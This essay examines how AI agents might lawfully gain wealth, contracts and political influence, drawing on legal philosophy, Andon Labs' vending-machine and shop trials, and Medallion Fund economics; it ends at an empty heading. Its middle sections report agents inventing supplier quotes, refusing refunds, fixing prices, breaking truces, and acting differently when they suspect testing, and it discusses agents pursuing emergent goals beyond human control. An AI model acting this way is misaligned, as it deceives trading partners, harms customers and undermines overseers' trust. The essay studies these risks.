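# How AI agents could gain wealth, contracts and political influence without breaking the law

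## What it means for an AI agent to gain power within the rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world, for example by sending messages, making payments and signing documents. Such an agent could gain money, assets, contracts and influence without breaking the law or the rules its designers gave it. This is called lawful accumulation. Discussions of how AI agents could gain power usually focus instead on rule-breaking, such as hacking a bank, deceiving operators or blackmailing an official. The invented example below shows how the steps of lawful accumulation connect.

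A small American software firm gives an agent $50,000 and asks it to grow the business. The agent writes a bookkeeping program for dentists and sells it for less than its rivals charge. On the agent's advice, the firm spends the first year's profit on a plot of land beside an electrical substation. The agent then recruits a dozen contractors for the firm, including a lawyer and a publicist. The county takes three years to approve a data centre, so the firm pays, under its own name, for a ballot campaign to cut the wait to six months. Voters pass the measure. The firm builds its data centre, which gives the agent more computing power to write more software.

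Nobody in this example lied, stole or threatened anyone, and American law allows each step. Yet the firm ends up with an income, land, a staff and a more favorable rule, all of which make further gains easier. The rule differs from the money and land because winning it changed the law, while they add to what the agent can do within the law.

### Side constraints and totals

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the term "side constraint" its usual sense in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint is a rule that an agent may not break, however much good breaking it would do. Nozick contrasted side constraints with goals. Suppose that telling one lie would prevent five other people from lying. An agent with the goal of reducing the number of lies should tell it, but an agent under the side constraint "do not lie" should refuse, even though the other five people will then lie.

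In an AI agent, such constraints would work as a filter. At each step they would rule out the forbidden acts, and the agent would pick whichever remaining act best serves its goal. Whether an act is allowed depends on what kind of act it is, not on how much the agent or its owner already has, so the thousandth honest purchase passes as easily as the first. Designers could add a rule about totals, such as "never manage more than $10 million", and some laws, especially antitrust law, do take size into account. But someone has to write such a rule, because it does not follow from "do not lie" or "do not steal".

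Nozick was mostly content with this. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Every fan chose to pay, so on Nozick's view nobody has grounds to complain about the result. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a fortune also gives its owner power over other people, including people who never bought a ticket, and that the fans may not have considered this when they paid. Cohen's reply also applies to the software firm. A dentist choosing a bookkeeping program compares prices and features, and has no reason to consider how the firm's profits will affect the county's planning rules.

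Nozick, the most famous defender of the view that people may accumulate any amount through fair steps, made one exception, for assets that others cannot do without. He thought nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like for the water.

### Honest, uncoerced, lawful

When people ask whether an agent acts fairly, they tend to conflate three tests: whether it is honest, whether it avoids theft and coercion, and whether it obeys the law. An act can pass two of these tests and fail the third.

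Bluffing about price is lawful but dishonest. A seller who would take $80,000 might tell a buyer that her lowest price is $100,000, intending the buyer to believe it. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but an official comment ordinarily exempts statements about the settlement a party would accept. An AI agent under a strict honesty constraint could not bluff this way, though it could decline to reveal its lowest price.

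Price-fixing can be unlawful even when it involves no deception. In the early 1970s the bar association of Fairfax County, Virginia, published a minimum fee schedule for lawyers, which anyone could read. The United States Supreme Court held in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) that the schedule was still illegal price-fixing. An agent constrained only to tell the truth and respect property could have joined the scheme.

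Some lawful and open acts rely on force. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city compel homeowners to sell, for compensation, so that a redevelopment plan could go ahead. An agent could persuade a city to do the same for its principal's warehouse without lying or breaking the law, and families would still lose their homes against their will. It is debatable whether the agent would be coercing them or only the city would. The instruction "do not coerce" doesn't settle this, so a designer who gives it to an agent needs to decide whether it covers such cases.

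Withholding information raises a similar problem. The software firm put its name on the ballot campaign, but it may never have mentioned that an AI system thought of the campaign. A ban on false statements would permit that omission. A duty to disclose whatever others would want to know would forbid it, but would also rule out much ordinary commerce.

### Who owns what an AI earns

AI systems cannot currently own anything because they lack legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that existing law places duties on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is at present rather like telling a cow to. AI systems also lack legal rights, so title, meaning legal ownership, goes to the person or firm whose name is on the account, deed or contract.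 Proposals to give AI-run companies legal personality would change that.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses the example of a start-up whose founder hands the market research, the prototype and the investor pitch to AI agents. To do the work well, the agents may need to buy data under contract, license someone's patent and close a funding round. If the data supplier fails to deliver, they may need to sue, but they lack standing in court. Kolt suggests that agents could get around this by enlisting humans. Websites such as Rent-A-Human already advertise people for hire to AI agents that need something done in the physical world.

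An agent can control an asset without holding title to it, meaning that it has the practical power to decide what happens to the asset. This arrangement is common. Shareholders own a large public company, for example, but its managers run it. In the software firm's case, the firm holds the deed to the land, but the agent picked the plot. How much control an agent has depends on things like who has the passwords, whether payments above some amount need a human signature, and whether the owner understands the business well enough to overrule a recommendation. The owner keeps the legal right to make the final decision and can revoke the agent's access or sell the land at any time. But an owner who approves four hundred recommendations a week without reading them still holds title while leaving most of the decisions to the agent.

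It also matters whose goal the agent is pursuing. An agent that acts for a person or firm, its principal, makes that principal richer and more powerful. If there is a danger, it is the familiar one that a few people will hold too much power, except that AI agents would give them far more capable staff.

An agent might instead serve goals of its own, which could be a distorted version of its instructions or something that emerged in training and that no human chose. It would need people or firms to hold title to assets for it, so it would have a reason to keep them content. This is an inference about future systems, based partly on the limits of current training methods. In *Law-Following AI*, their longer treatment of the subject, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will stick to what its principal intends.

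An agent can also run a company. The company is a legal person, so it can own property, hire and sue, while the agent makes the decisions. The agent may be working for the shareholders or for some goal of its own. The company's contracts and accounts could look the same either way, at least while growth serves both aims.

### Where the idea comes from

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the fullest telling of this scenario, a short story that Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret team inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world, mainly by making things people want to buy. In the first days, the team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on rented computers. But most steps of the plan involve hiding something.

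| Step in the story | What it yields | What the Omegas hide or break |
|---|---|---|
| Online piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | About $1 million a day | Thousands of accounts in the names of fictitious people |
| Animated series, most episodes 49 cents each | Over $100 million a day after three months | Fake suppliers and a disinformation campaign about who makes the films |
| Data centres and inventions | Better computers and a hold on every field of technology | Shell companies, and research reports under false authorship |
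| Community jobs and political donations | Public gratitude and friendly politicians | The common owner behind the companies |
| Free news channels | Trust, and later persuasion | Proxy owners, false credit for Prometheus's scoops, bribes |
| Elections | Governments that share the Omegas' programme | Prometheus's hand in choosing candidates, and coups against rulers who resist |

Even without the items in the right-hand column, the Omegas still provide cheap entertainment, free courses, pleasant jobs and donations that politicians are glad to have. But their success depends heavily on secrecy. Their chief executive warns them at the outset that governments would do almost anything to shut the project down if they knew of it. If the team had been honest, it would have faced regulators and rivals within weeks, though we can't tell from a story whether they could have stopped it. Prometheus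 also isn't free to act on its own. The Omegas keep it off the internet because they fear it might pursue its own goals, and they hold the power it wins.

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) consider how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. They argue that such a system would seek control of the American House and Senate through lobbying, because this would take a fraction of the time and energy that other means would. Favourable laws would increase its influence, which would help it get more such laws passed. They cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's claim that 0.05 percent of the population can consistently get laws passed against the majority's wishes. They also expect that an AI could work through a network of corporations, each legally a person, and dominate the market within a decade.

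These are assertions more than findings. The paper does not quantify the "fraction", and Lessig was writing about human donors, who can vote and have friends in office. Pistono and Yampolskiy also assume a system that lies and hides throughout. Still, lobbying and founding companies don't require lying, so both ideas also apply to an agent that doesn't lie.

*Law-Following AI* examines how to make AI agents obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two designs. An "AI henchman" is loyal to its principal and treats the law only as a set of risks. It will often comply, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law whenever that benefits its principal. A law-following AI is also loyal, but obeys the law as a "side constraint". To make sense of an AI obeying the law, they propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily any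 rights.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's claim is narrower than their title suggests. They put the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law first rather than insisting that agents obey every law, and they allow that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk. They think the case is strongest for agents that wield government power. They are unsure about private business, where most of the money is, and say they have no strong view on how to regulate agents with private principals.

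Critics have mainly asked whether the obedience would be genuine. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points to experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which some models used deception to pursue an ordinary business goal, and suggests that agents might comply only while they believe they are being observed. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that developers who train systems to score well on tests of legal compliance may produce systems that are good at finding loopholes. Kolt's own article borrows a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which an AI given the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal "maximum profit legally" comes up with tricks that no human would recognise as tricks. Kolt doubts that penalties could deal with this. He suggests that a better hope is an agent that respects the purpose of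 a law as well as its wording, but he regards it as an open question whether anyone can build one.

If someone does, the software firm's agent would pass, because property and contract law exist largely to let people trade and grow rich, and ballot measures exist to let people change rules they dislike. O'Keefe and colleagues list excessive concentration of power among their unsolved problems, but their example is a single judge whose ruling could redirect every law-following AI at once. They do not discuss an agent, or an agent's owner, who keeps gaining wealth and influence legally.

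Another difficulty with law as a constraint is that an agent can help to change what is legal, though it can't change what counts as a lie. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent judge legality by predicting how a court would rule. They would forbid it to count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. They don't list paying for a campaign to change the statute, and it would be strange if they did, since firms do this all the time. Kolt imagines an agent that helps draft rules and writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations because they remove obstacles to its own transactions. Agents' influence over the law also weakens one of the best arguments for O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. They prefer law to the values of AI developers because a democratic public stands behind the law, which is less true of a law that agents spent money to shape.

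Even if agents always obeyed, we still wouldn't know how much wealth and power one could gain, for itself or for the legal owner of the assets, while telling the truth, taking nothing by force and keeping to the law. We also wouldn't know what would stop it before humans lost control.

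## AI agents running real and simulated businesses

The best-documented trials of AI agents with money and a profit goal come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. It has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café, and built a simulated business that it can run repeatedly. The real businesses have earned little or nothing. In the simulation, the best agent now turns $500 into about $15,000 in a year.

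### The office shop

In 2025 Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic had an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler. *Project Vend*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces the start of Claudius's instructions: "You are the owner of a vending machine." The agent legally owned nothing, but it made most of the decisions an owner would make.

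Claudius ran the shop badly and lost money, and Anthropic lists many of its errors. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and it sold them the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who argued with it, and it offered Anthropic's staff 25 percent off even though they were nearly all of its customers. For a time it told people to send their payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic's main guess is that Claudius gave in to customers too easily because companies train these models to be helpful assistants.

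Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect money before placing an order. Weekly losses became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

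A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This is probably a reason for caution about relying on AI agents to supervise other AI agents.

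Twice the agents came close to breaking the law by accident. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents responded enthusiastically until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to watch for shoplifters, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases a person who knew better stepped in. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so a human had to check each purchase.

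Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the vending machine agent in their own newsroom, and they succeeded. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the journalists talked it into giving away the snacks and the console.

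These sums are small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of just over $14,000. The agents' own poor judgement was their main limitation, and newer models have already improved on it.

### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and art prints. Il Sole 24 Ore puts the budget at $100,000. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and left an agent, Luna, to "do whatever it wanted with it", in the company's words, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna handles stock, prices, suppliers and hiring. Human staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

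It is unclear whether the shop makes money. Thirteen days in, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, on the shop's website, that revenue was growing, but gave no figures. It also said it had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment. Luna admitted that some people came only because an AI ran the shop, which had just been on the front page of the New York Times. Its first weeks are therefore a poor guide to the remaining three years.

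The published figures for the Stockholm café are poor. It opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left in the bank. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* puts the starting budget at over $21,000 and says much of the spending was on setup. A later summary, ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, gives a loss of $6,000 under Gemini, after which Andon Labs switched the café to an OpenAI GPT model.

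Some of the losses came from unsuitable purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the Hall of Shame.

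### Hiring people

An agent that runs on a server cannot carry a box or pour a coffee. The simplest lawful way around this is to hire people, who will do the physical work for a wage without being tricked or threatened.

The agents have handled hiring fairly well. To find a barista, the café's agent posted the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026). Luna did much the same in San Francisco and hired two full-time workers.

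Since Luna lacks legal personality, Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay. The company says that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but adds "For now." The café has also passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune. Andon Labs holds the shop's lease, while Luna picks the staff and runs their working day. Luna owns no part of the shop, although the shop's website calls Andon Market "AI-owned" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner".

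This arrangement gives humans two chances to stop an agent. The company can refuse to sign, and the staff can refuse an order or point out that it makes no sense, as the baristas did with the eggs. The staff are a weaker check when each of them sees less of what the agent is doing. Two people in one shop notice nearly everything, but if an agent spread a project over two hundred people in forty towns, each of them might see only an ordinary job.

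For now, cost is a tighter limit on hiring. An agent can read applications far faster than a manager can, but it must still pay each worker. The café's sales in its first weeks fell far short of its spending, so the baristas' jobs depended on Andon Labs' budget. An agent could hire at scale only if it had a rich backer or a profitable business.

Buying single errands is cheaper than employing staff. The agents running Andon Labs' office machines already do this on a tiny scale, since they can pay the company to restock the machines. Sites such as Rent-A-Human would let an agent buy errands from strangers, without an employer who might ask what the errand is for. These sites list people willing to work for agents, but that doesn't show that agents have given them much work. The handful of hires in San Francisco and Stockholm are better evidence that agents give people work, but a company backed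 every one of those contracts.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

A real café can't be rerun, so if it fails, it is hard to tell whether the agent, the location or bad luck was the cause. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* avoids this problem by simulating the business. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, pays them, stocks the machine from storage and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine's site costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some simulated suppliers are dishonest, others go bankrupt, and customers write in to demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

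Under its instructions, the agent's primary goal is profit, and only its bank account balance at the end of the year counts.

In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut, trade with and email each other, but each gets its own score.

Scores have climbed quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July. Two OpenAI models have since passed it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from late September, puts GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 and the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol close behind. Running Astra for a year costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, against $104 for Sol. After subtracting those fees and the $500 starting money, the two made similar profits, about $14,200 for Astra and $13,800 for Sol.

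Both are still well short of what seems possible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's score. The estimate was calculated from daily profits, without a person playing the game, so it may overstate how well humans would do.

Competition cuts earnings sharply. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone but $10,530 in the Arena, even though it won three of its four games there. As long as rivals keep competing, this limit on an agent's income doesn't depend on human slowness or inattention, because AI rivals can undercut each other as well as human ones can, and probably faster.

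### Invented quotes, unpaid refunds and broken truces

Many of the agents lied. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

The most common lie is an invented quote from another supplier. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that. In another run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and claimed that its last distributor had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, and GPT-6 Sol told similar lies. An invented quote goes further than an ordinary bluff about the most a buyer would pay, because it is a false claim about someone else's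 offer.

Customers did badly too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and continued to sell stock it had promised to withdraw.

Price cartels also formed in the Arena. Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games, although at one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it. The law treats rivals quite differently if they keep prices high by watching one another, without an agreement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

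Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while Kimi K3 kept losing sales to its cheaper rivals. The 11 broken truces are not necessarily all misconduct, because a truce in a price war is itself a kind of price-fixing. Breaking it deceives the other seller but gives customers cheaper drinks. An agent that must both keep its word and obey the law would have to refuse the truce at the start, because once it has agreed, it can't do both.

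Of everything the agents tried, selling wholesale to competitors came closest to gaining power over others by honest trade, since it required no lies. Fable 5 planned to become a rival's wholesaler and make him depend on it, so that it could influence his prices. Opus 5 went into wholesale without anyone suggesting it, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Selling stock to a competitor is normal business, but attaching pricing conditions like these can cause trouble under antitrust law.

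### Does honesty cost money?

Some of these lies clearly saved money. The soda lie saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got 40 percent off from a supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer that bought from no one else, and it credited unpaid refunds with saving it hundreds of dollars over the year. An agent that gave up these tricks and changed nothing else would presumably have earned less.

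But the totals don't show that agents that lie do better overall. The table lists the average balance in solo runs next to the conduct that Andon Labs found.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, broke truces |
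| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, never accepted a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below $7,343 | No deception found, some price-fixing |

The most profitable model was honest, but so was one of the least profitable. The Arena games also show no consistent link between honesty and profit. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, but beat it when they competed. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised this in April 2026 as a win for clean tactics. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though Andon Labs also used GPT-5.5 as its example of a model that scores well without misconduct. Fable 5 was the only model to start cartels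 in its five Arena games, and it came last. Opus 5 broke 11 truces and finished narrowly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September GPT-6 Sol won after lying to suppliers.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception of earlier Claude models and earned much less. This is the best case for the view that honesty reduces profit, but most of the reasons the paper gives for the low earnings have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times. It did much better with its reasoning effort set one level lower, perhaps because it filled its working memory less often and so forgot less. Honesty explains at most part of the difference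 in supplier prices. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, and it could have done so partly by telling lies that Opus 4.8 didn't.

The models in the table differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing them can't isolate how honesty affects their balances. A better experiment would use one model, tell it in half of the runs never to state anything false, and compare the balances. The difference might be close to zero for Astra and hundreds of dollars or more for Opus 5.5.

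The results also rest on few runs. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and the September post averages six. Opus 5's record beat Opus 4.7's score by $245, but the margin of error was about $2,100 on one score and $1,200 on the other, so the results don't show which model is better. Counts of misconduct are also uncertain. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Each run contains thousands of messages, but they are not independent tests, because one decision can affect many later messages. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and could then keep repeating the same decision.

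Still, a few runs are enough to show that a model can rank first without lying, and that several models will lie and fix prices when their instructions mention only profit. We can't infer from these runs how often either would happen in a real company.

Lying is also less risky in the simulation than in most markets. The supplier who matched Opus 5.5's false price never asked to see an invoice. An agent scored on a single year has little reason to protect its reputation beyond that year, and it faces no lawsuits. But bluffing is common in real wholesale negotiations, and suppliers often don't check what they're told, so lying would probably still be of some use outside the simulation.

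Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to join a cartel, but apparently because it expected a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent with a side constraint against price-fixing would refuse whether or not it expected a penalty. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that the models' suspicion that they are in a simulation should not reassure anyone. No one has shown that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from reality, as people can tell a video game from life.

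An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year. It recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its low score may reflect how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested more than how well it would run a business.

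## Trading and forecasting: the Medallion Fund

An AI agent that trades in financial markets needs only money, data and an account in its principal's name, and it can reinvest each month's profit the next month. It doesn't need the stock, staff and customers that slow a shop's growth. If trading skill could compound wealth without limit, trading would be the fastest lawful route to power. The best test of this so far is the Medallion Fund, which humans built but whose trades come from computer models.

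### Many small bets

The mathematician Jim Simons, once a code breaker for the US government, founded the firm Renaissance Technologies and staffed it with scientists instead of Wall Street veterans. *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) describes how the scientists searched terabytes of data for patterns that predicted price changes. Before fees, the firm's main fund, Medallion, returned an average of 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year.

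*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that Medallion holds thousands of positions at once, some that profit if a price rises and others if it falls. It sometimes keeps them for a week or two, but often for much less. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 percent of its trades.

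Suppose a trader is right 50.75 percent of the time, each trade wins or loses one dollar, and no trade affects another. The trader then gains 1.5 cents per trade on average. After 100 trades, the trader still has about a 40 percent chance of being behind. After 10,000 trades the chance is about 7 percent, and after a million it is negligible. The chance falls because the expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of trades, while the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number. Real trades often win or lose together, so a real fund needs more of them to make a loss equally unlikely.

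Gregory Zuckerman, whose 2019 book made the returns public, told Whyte that people overlook the fund's "ample and cheap leverage", meaning borrowed money. If an investor borrows four dollars for each dollar of their own, a portfolio that earns 12 percent a year returns 60 percent on the investor's money, before interest. Losses also grow fivefold, so lenders offer good terms only to borrowers with steady results, which Medallion's many small bets provided. The fund also needed very low trading costs, since a trade expected to gain 1.5 cents loses money if it costs two cents to make. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, thinks Renaissance must be exceptionally good at keeping these costs down, and adds that its employees rarely leave and take its secrets with them.

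Outsiders can't check much of this. Simons said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American markets, studied Renaissance after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light and found nothing. But in 2021 Renaissance's executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a dispute over option contracts that had lowered the tax on Medallion's gains. The dispute makes Medallion a less clear example of getting rich within the rules, although it did not concern how the fund chose its trades.

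### Why nobody turned $100 into $398.7 million

The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion from the start of 1988 to the end of 2018 would have grown to $398.7 million, before fees and with all gains reinvested. That is a compound return of 63.3 percent a year, which is below the 66 percent average because uneven returns compound more slowly than steady ones. The same $100 in the American stock market would have grown to $1,910. Even an investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have ended with only $331,288.

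No investor received anything like Cornell's sum. Medallion's fees rose to 5 percent of assets and 44 percent of profits, and LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* puts the average return after fees at 39.2 percent. The fund also stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993 and removed all outside investors in 2005, by Oster and Burton's account, leaving only employees. At times it did not let investors reinvest their gains.

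Medallion paid out its profits instead of reinvesting them, so it stayed at about $10 billion even though it returned more than 29 percent after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018. If it had reinvested its profits and still earned 29 percent a year, it would have held almost $100 billion after those nine years. At a constant $10 billion, a 29 percent return yields $2.9 billion a year, or $26 billion in total.

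Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, writes that the fund hasn't grown much larger because it pays out nearly everything it earns to stay small and nimble. He expects its owners to get worse returns wherever they put that money next, probably much worse. Renaissance's own larger funds, which are open to outsiders, gained 8.5 and 3.2 percent in 2018, while Medallion gained 76 percent.

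### The capacity limit

Medallion stays small because large orders move prices. A buyer who wants a few shares pays the lowest price on offer, but a buyer who wants a million uses up the cheapest offers and has to pay more for the rest, which reduces the gain the buyer predicted. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) includes this cost in its simulated trades, using a common rule of thumb that the cost per dollar traded rises with the square root of the order's size.

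Suppose a fund with capital W makes every trade larger in proportion to W. Its yearly return is then

a − c√W

where a is the return a very small fund would earn and c measures how quickly the fund's own trades eat into it. Yearly profit is the return times the capital:

aW − cW^1.5

One more dollar of capital adds a − 1.5c√W to the profit. This is positive while the fund is small and reaches zero when √W = 2a/3c. Profit therefore peaks at

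W* = (2a/3c)²

Substituting this into the first formula gives a return of a − 2a/3 = a/3. At its most profitable size, the fund loses two thirds of its original return to its own effect on prices.

For illustration, let a be 60 percent and the return at $10 billion be 30 percent. These are round numbers, since nobody outside Renaissance knows the real ones.

| Capital | Yearly return | Yearly profit |
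|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 45% | $1.1 billion |
| $10 billion | 30% | $3.0 billion |
| $17.8 billion | 20% | $3.6 billion |
| $30 billion | 8% | $2.4 billion |
| $40 billion | 0% | Nothing |

The owners would want to stop growing the fund well before the peak. Going from $10 billion to $17.8 billion adds only about $0.56 billion a year in profit, a 7 percent return on the extra money. If they can earn 10 percent elsewhere, they should stop at about $12.3 billion. So Medallion's refusal to grow is what the formula predicts for owners who simply want the most money.

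Wealth compounds until the strategy reaches its limit, after which it earns a roughly fixed sum each year, however rich its owner is. Without this limit, $10 billion growing at Medallion's rate would overtake half of the world's wealth within a few decades. Like price competition between the simulated vending machines, the limit doesn't depend on humans being slow, since AI sellers can also raise their prices when they notice a large buyer.

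### Ways around the limit

An agent could earn more by trading in more markets. If ten separate markets each had the capacity in the table, the peak profit would be ten times higher, about $36 billion a year. That is more than the $31.8 billion Simons was worth when he died. Human labor does limit how many markets a fund can cover, because someone has to find each new pattern and notice when it stops working, and Renaissance employs about 300 people. An agent that could do this research itself could cover far more markets.

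Running more copies of one agent would help much less, because the copies tend to make the same trades. In early 2026 a company let users fund thousands of agents, all running on the same model, to trade novelty cryptocurrencies. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, so they count as one large buyer in the formula.

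Holding investments for longer also raises the limit. A fund that expects a share to rise over a year can spend weeks buying it in small amounts. But it then makes far fewer bets, so luck takes longer to average out, and longer-range forecasts are usually worse. Renaissance's larger funds trade more slowly than Medallion, and their ordinary results suggest that Medallion's skill doesn't carry over easily to slower trading.

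An agent whose trading had reached its limit could keep investing the payouts in private assets, which can absorb the most money. It could buy whole companies, build power plants or, like the software firm described earlier, buy land next to a substation. People invest trillions of dollars this way. The agent could not expect to earn 60 percent a year, because sellers bargain, rivals bid and money can be tied up for years.

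Payouts can also buy political influence, even when the fund itself has stopped growing. Oster and Burton report that Simons and his wife gave more than $109 million to Democratic candidates and committees from 2015 on, while Mercer and his daughter became major donors to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

### When a better forecast is legal

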